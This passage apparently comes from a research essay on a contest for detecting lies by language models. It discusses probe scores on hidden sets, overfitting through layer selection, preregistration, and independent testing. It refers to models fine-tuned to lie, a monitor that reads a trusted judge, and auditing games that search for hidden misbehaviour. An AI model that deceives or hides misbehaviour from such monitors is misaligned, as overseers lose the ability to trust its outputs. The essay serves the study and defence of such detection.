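The organisers scored 30 white-box entries on ten hidden sets. Al Zami and colleagues recomputed the averages over eight of those sets because they could not read the models behind the other two. The top entry averaged 0.868, about 0.10 below the best score on the public leaderboard.

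This gap could mean that teams had adapted their detectors to Iris and Notus, or that the hidden sets were harder. The best score on each set ranged from 0.992 down to 0.610. The lowest was on a set from Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which players bluff about their roles. A low score on that set is weak evidence against any one detector, since the labels may be wrong.

A simple probe scored higher on the hidden sets than another had on the leaderboard. The organisers' baseline "mean probe" averaged 0.644 on Iris and Notus. A probe that Al Zami and colleagues trained on the usual instruction pairs and read at the middle layer averaged 0.784 on the eight hidden sets, which would have placed it fifth. But on five of the eight, it scored no more than 0.01 above the level that one random direction in 40 reaches, so a probe could place fifth while hardly detecting lies on most of the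 datasets.

In the official runs on the Qwen models, the white-box detectors may also have been reading different models from the ones that wrote the lies. The organisers fixed a fault in their starter kit on 22 July, and Al Zami and colleagues could not establish whether those runs had applied the fine-tuning that made the models lie.

Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* reads layer 23 of the trusted judge while the judge processes the conversation, and does not read the suspect's activations. This is a good way to build a monitor, but even a perfect score would give a feature realist no evidence that the suspect model represents its own lies.

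### Prediction and accommodation

Organisers hide test data because they assume that a detector's success counts for more when its builder could not have fitted it to that data. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about this assumption. They distinguish prediction, in which a theory fits results that were not used to build it, from accommodation, in which someone builds a theory to fit known results.

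John Worrall defends this view in *New Evidence for Old* (2002), arguing that how the theorist used the evidence matters and when it was discovered does not. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein explained it in 1915. Einstein did not use it to set any adjustable quantity in general relativity, so it supports his theory as strongly as a new discovery would. When scientists do use data to set an adjustable quantity, the data support that value on the assumption that the general theory is right, but they don't support the theory itself.

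Suppose a builder claims that some layer of a model represents truth, and picks layer 34 because it scores best on the test set. On Worrall's view, the scores support picking layer 34 if we assume that some layer represents truth, but they don't support that assumption.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give prediction a more modest role. They imagine two researchers fitting curves to noisy data. One fits her curve to all the data, while the other fits hers to some of the data and correctly predicts the rest. The first researcher may have overfitted by bending her curve to follow the noise, and the second's correct predictions are evidence that she avoided this. But if we can see that the first researcher properly penalised complicated curves, we no longer need evidence from prediction, and her curve may be the better one because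 she used more data.

On this account, if all we know about the tuning is that a builder tuned a probe on the test data, we should be more suspicious of her. We should be less suspicious if she publishes every layer and setting she tried, and the choice made little difference.

Mayo objects to any general ban on using data twice. A teacher who averages her students' exam scores derives the claim "the class average is 1,121" entirely from the data that support it. The claim is still very well tested, because the procedure would hardly have produced that figure if the average were different. For Mayo, selection matters only when it makes the test less severe, so we have to assess the harm case by case.

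Suppose a probe has no signal at any of 16 layers, and its AUROC at each layer varies around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.03. If the builder chose the layer in advance, a score of 0.55 has a severity of about 0.95. If the builder instead reports the best of the 16 layers, and their scores are independent, a probe without signal would reach 0.55 about 54 per cent of the time, so the severity drops to 0.46. A best score of 0.70 would still be excellent evidence of some signal, because noise of this size would almost never produce it.

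But sampling noise may be the wrong alternative to consider. On several of the hidden sets, one random direction in 40 reached about 0.80. A builder with 16 independent random directions would have a one-in-three chance of finding at least one that good. Choosing the layer therefore weakens the evidence against an arbitrary direction that happens to separate the two groups, even though it doesn't weaken the evidence against noise.

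All these philosophers would distrust a score if the probe's builder concealed how she selected it, but they disagree about selection that she discloses. Mayo's approach suits probes best when the builder has recorded everything she tried, because we can then calculate how much the selection weakens the evidence. Without that record, Hitchcock and Sober's general suspicion is the sensible default.

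### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration means writing down the hypothesis, the method and the main measure before seeing the results. Al Zami and colleagues preregistered a protocol before they read any example from the contest's hidden sets, specifying their main detector and which layer and part of each answer it would read. That detector came 16th. It would have come 11th without its knowledge component, and this simpler version would have come third if it had read the models' reasoning as well as their answers. Variants they tried afterwards ranked between 11th and 28th. Without preregistration, they could have chosen the best version after seeing the scores and reported third place using only accurate numbers.

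They also published predictions that failed. They had expected characters who answered more varied questions to yield a better deception direction, but the direction averaged 0.904 on five datasets with 30 extra questions of the original sort, while the typical result with 30 varied ones was 0.890.

A preregistered test can still be weak. Al Zami and colleagues fixed 11 criteria in advance for replicating their knowledge direction, and a direction built from new questions met all of them. But the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original, and they scored it on the same examples, so it could hardly have failed. They acknowledge that the agreement is not independent evidence.

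A fixed detector also doesn't show how many others its builder discarded. Team JSR published a cryptographic hash of its probe, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file, so the organisers can check that they have the exact probe the team submitted. EleutherAI's detector was one product of a month in which two researchers and their coding agents evaluated about 290 modules. Most of EleutherAI's leaderboard submissions tested hypotheses the team had written down in advance, which made each result easier to interpret, but the team still learned something about Iris and Notus from every result.

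### Builders and outside testers

A probe's builder usually knows better than anyone which proxies it might follow, because she knows where the training examples came from, who wrote them and which properties always occurred together. But she also benefits if the probe passes, and even an honest builder may think less hard about a flaw that would make it fail.

Outside testers have less reason to protect the probe, but they may not know where to look. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) describes games in which auditors searched models for hidden misbehaviour. With hints, methods based on adversarial attacks identified the right model every time. In the rounds with language models, effective methods needed a hint about the kind of data on which the model misbehaved. An outsider who tests a probe without seeing its training data is in a similar position, and may spend a large budget testing differences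 unrelated to the probe's proxies.

Outsiders who choose test data also have incentives. Cadenza Labs paid its dataset teams to write lies that existing detectors should miss. This guards against an easy test, but it biases the test against the detectors those teams had in mind, as generally happens when a test is built to make a particular method fail.

Keeping the test data secret also makes failures harder to learn from. EleutherAI knew that its probes had fallen to chance on the leaderboard, but it couldn't inspect the examples to see why. It also had several possible reasons why text-only judges succeeded, but couldn't decide between them while the validation data was hidden. The organisers can fix this by releasing the data once the ranking is final and collecting new data for the next contest.

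A test can draw on the builder's knowledge and still be independent if the builder and the tester contribute at different stages. The builder can freeze the probe, then hand over its training data and a list of the proxies she suspects it detects instead of the concept. An outside tester can write examples that separate the concept from each proxy, add others that the builder did not think of, and run simple baselines before scoring the probe. The builder learns the results only at the end, when the tester publishes all of them. This takes more work than a leaderboard, and it still depends on the builder or the tester thinking of the right proxies. But if the builder leaves a proxy off her list, she cannot also choose test data that hides it.
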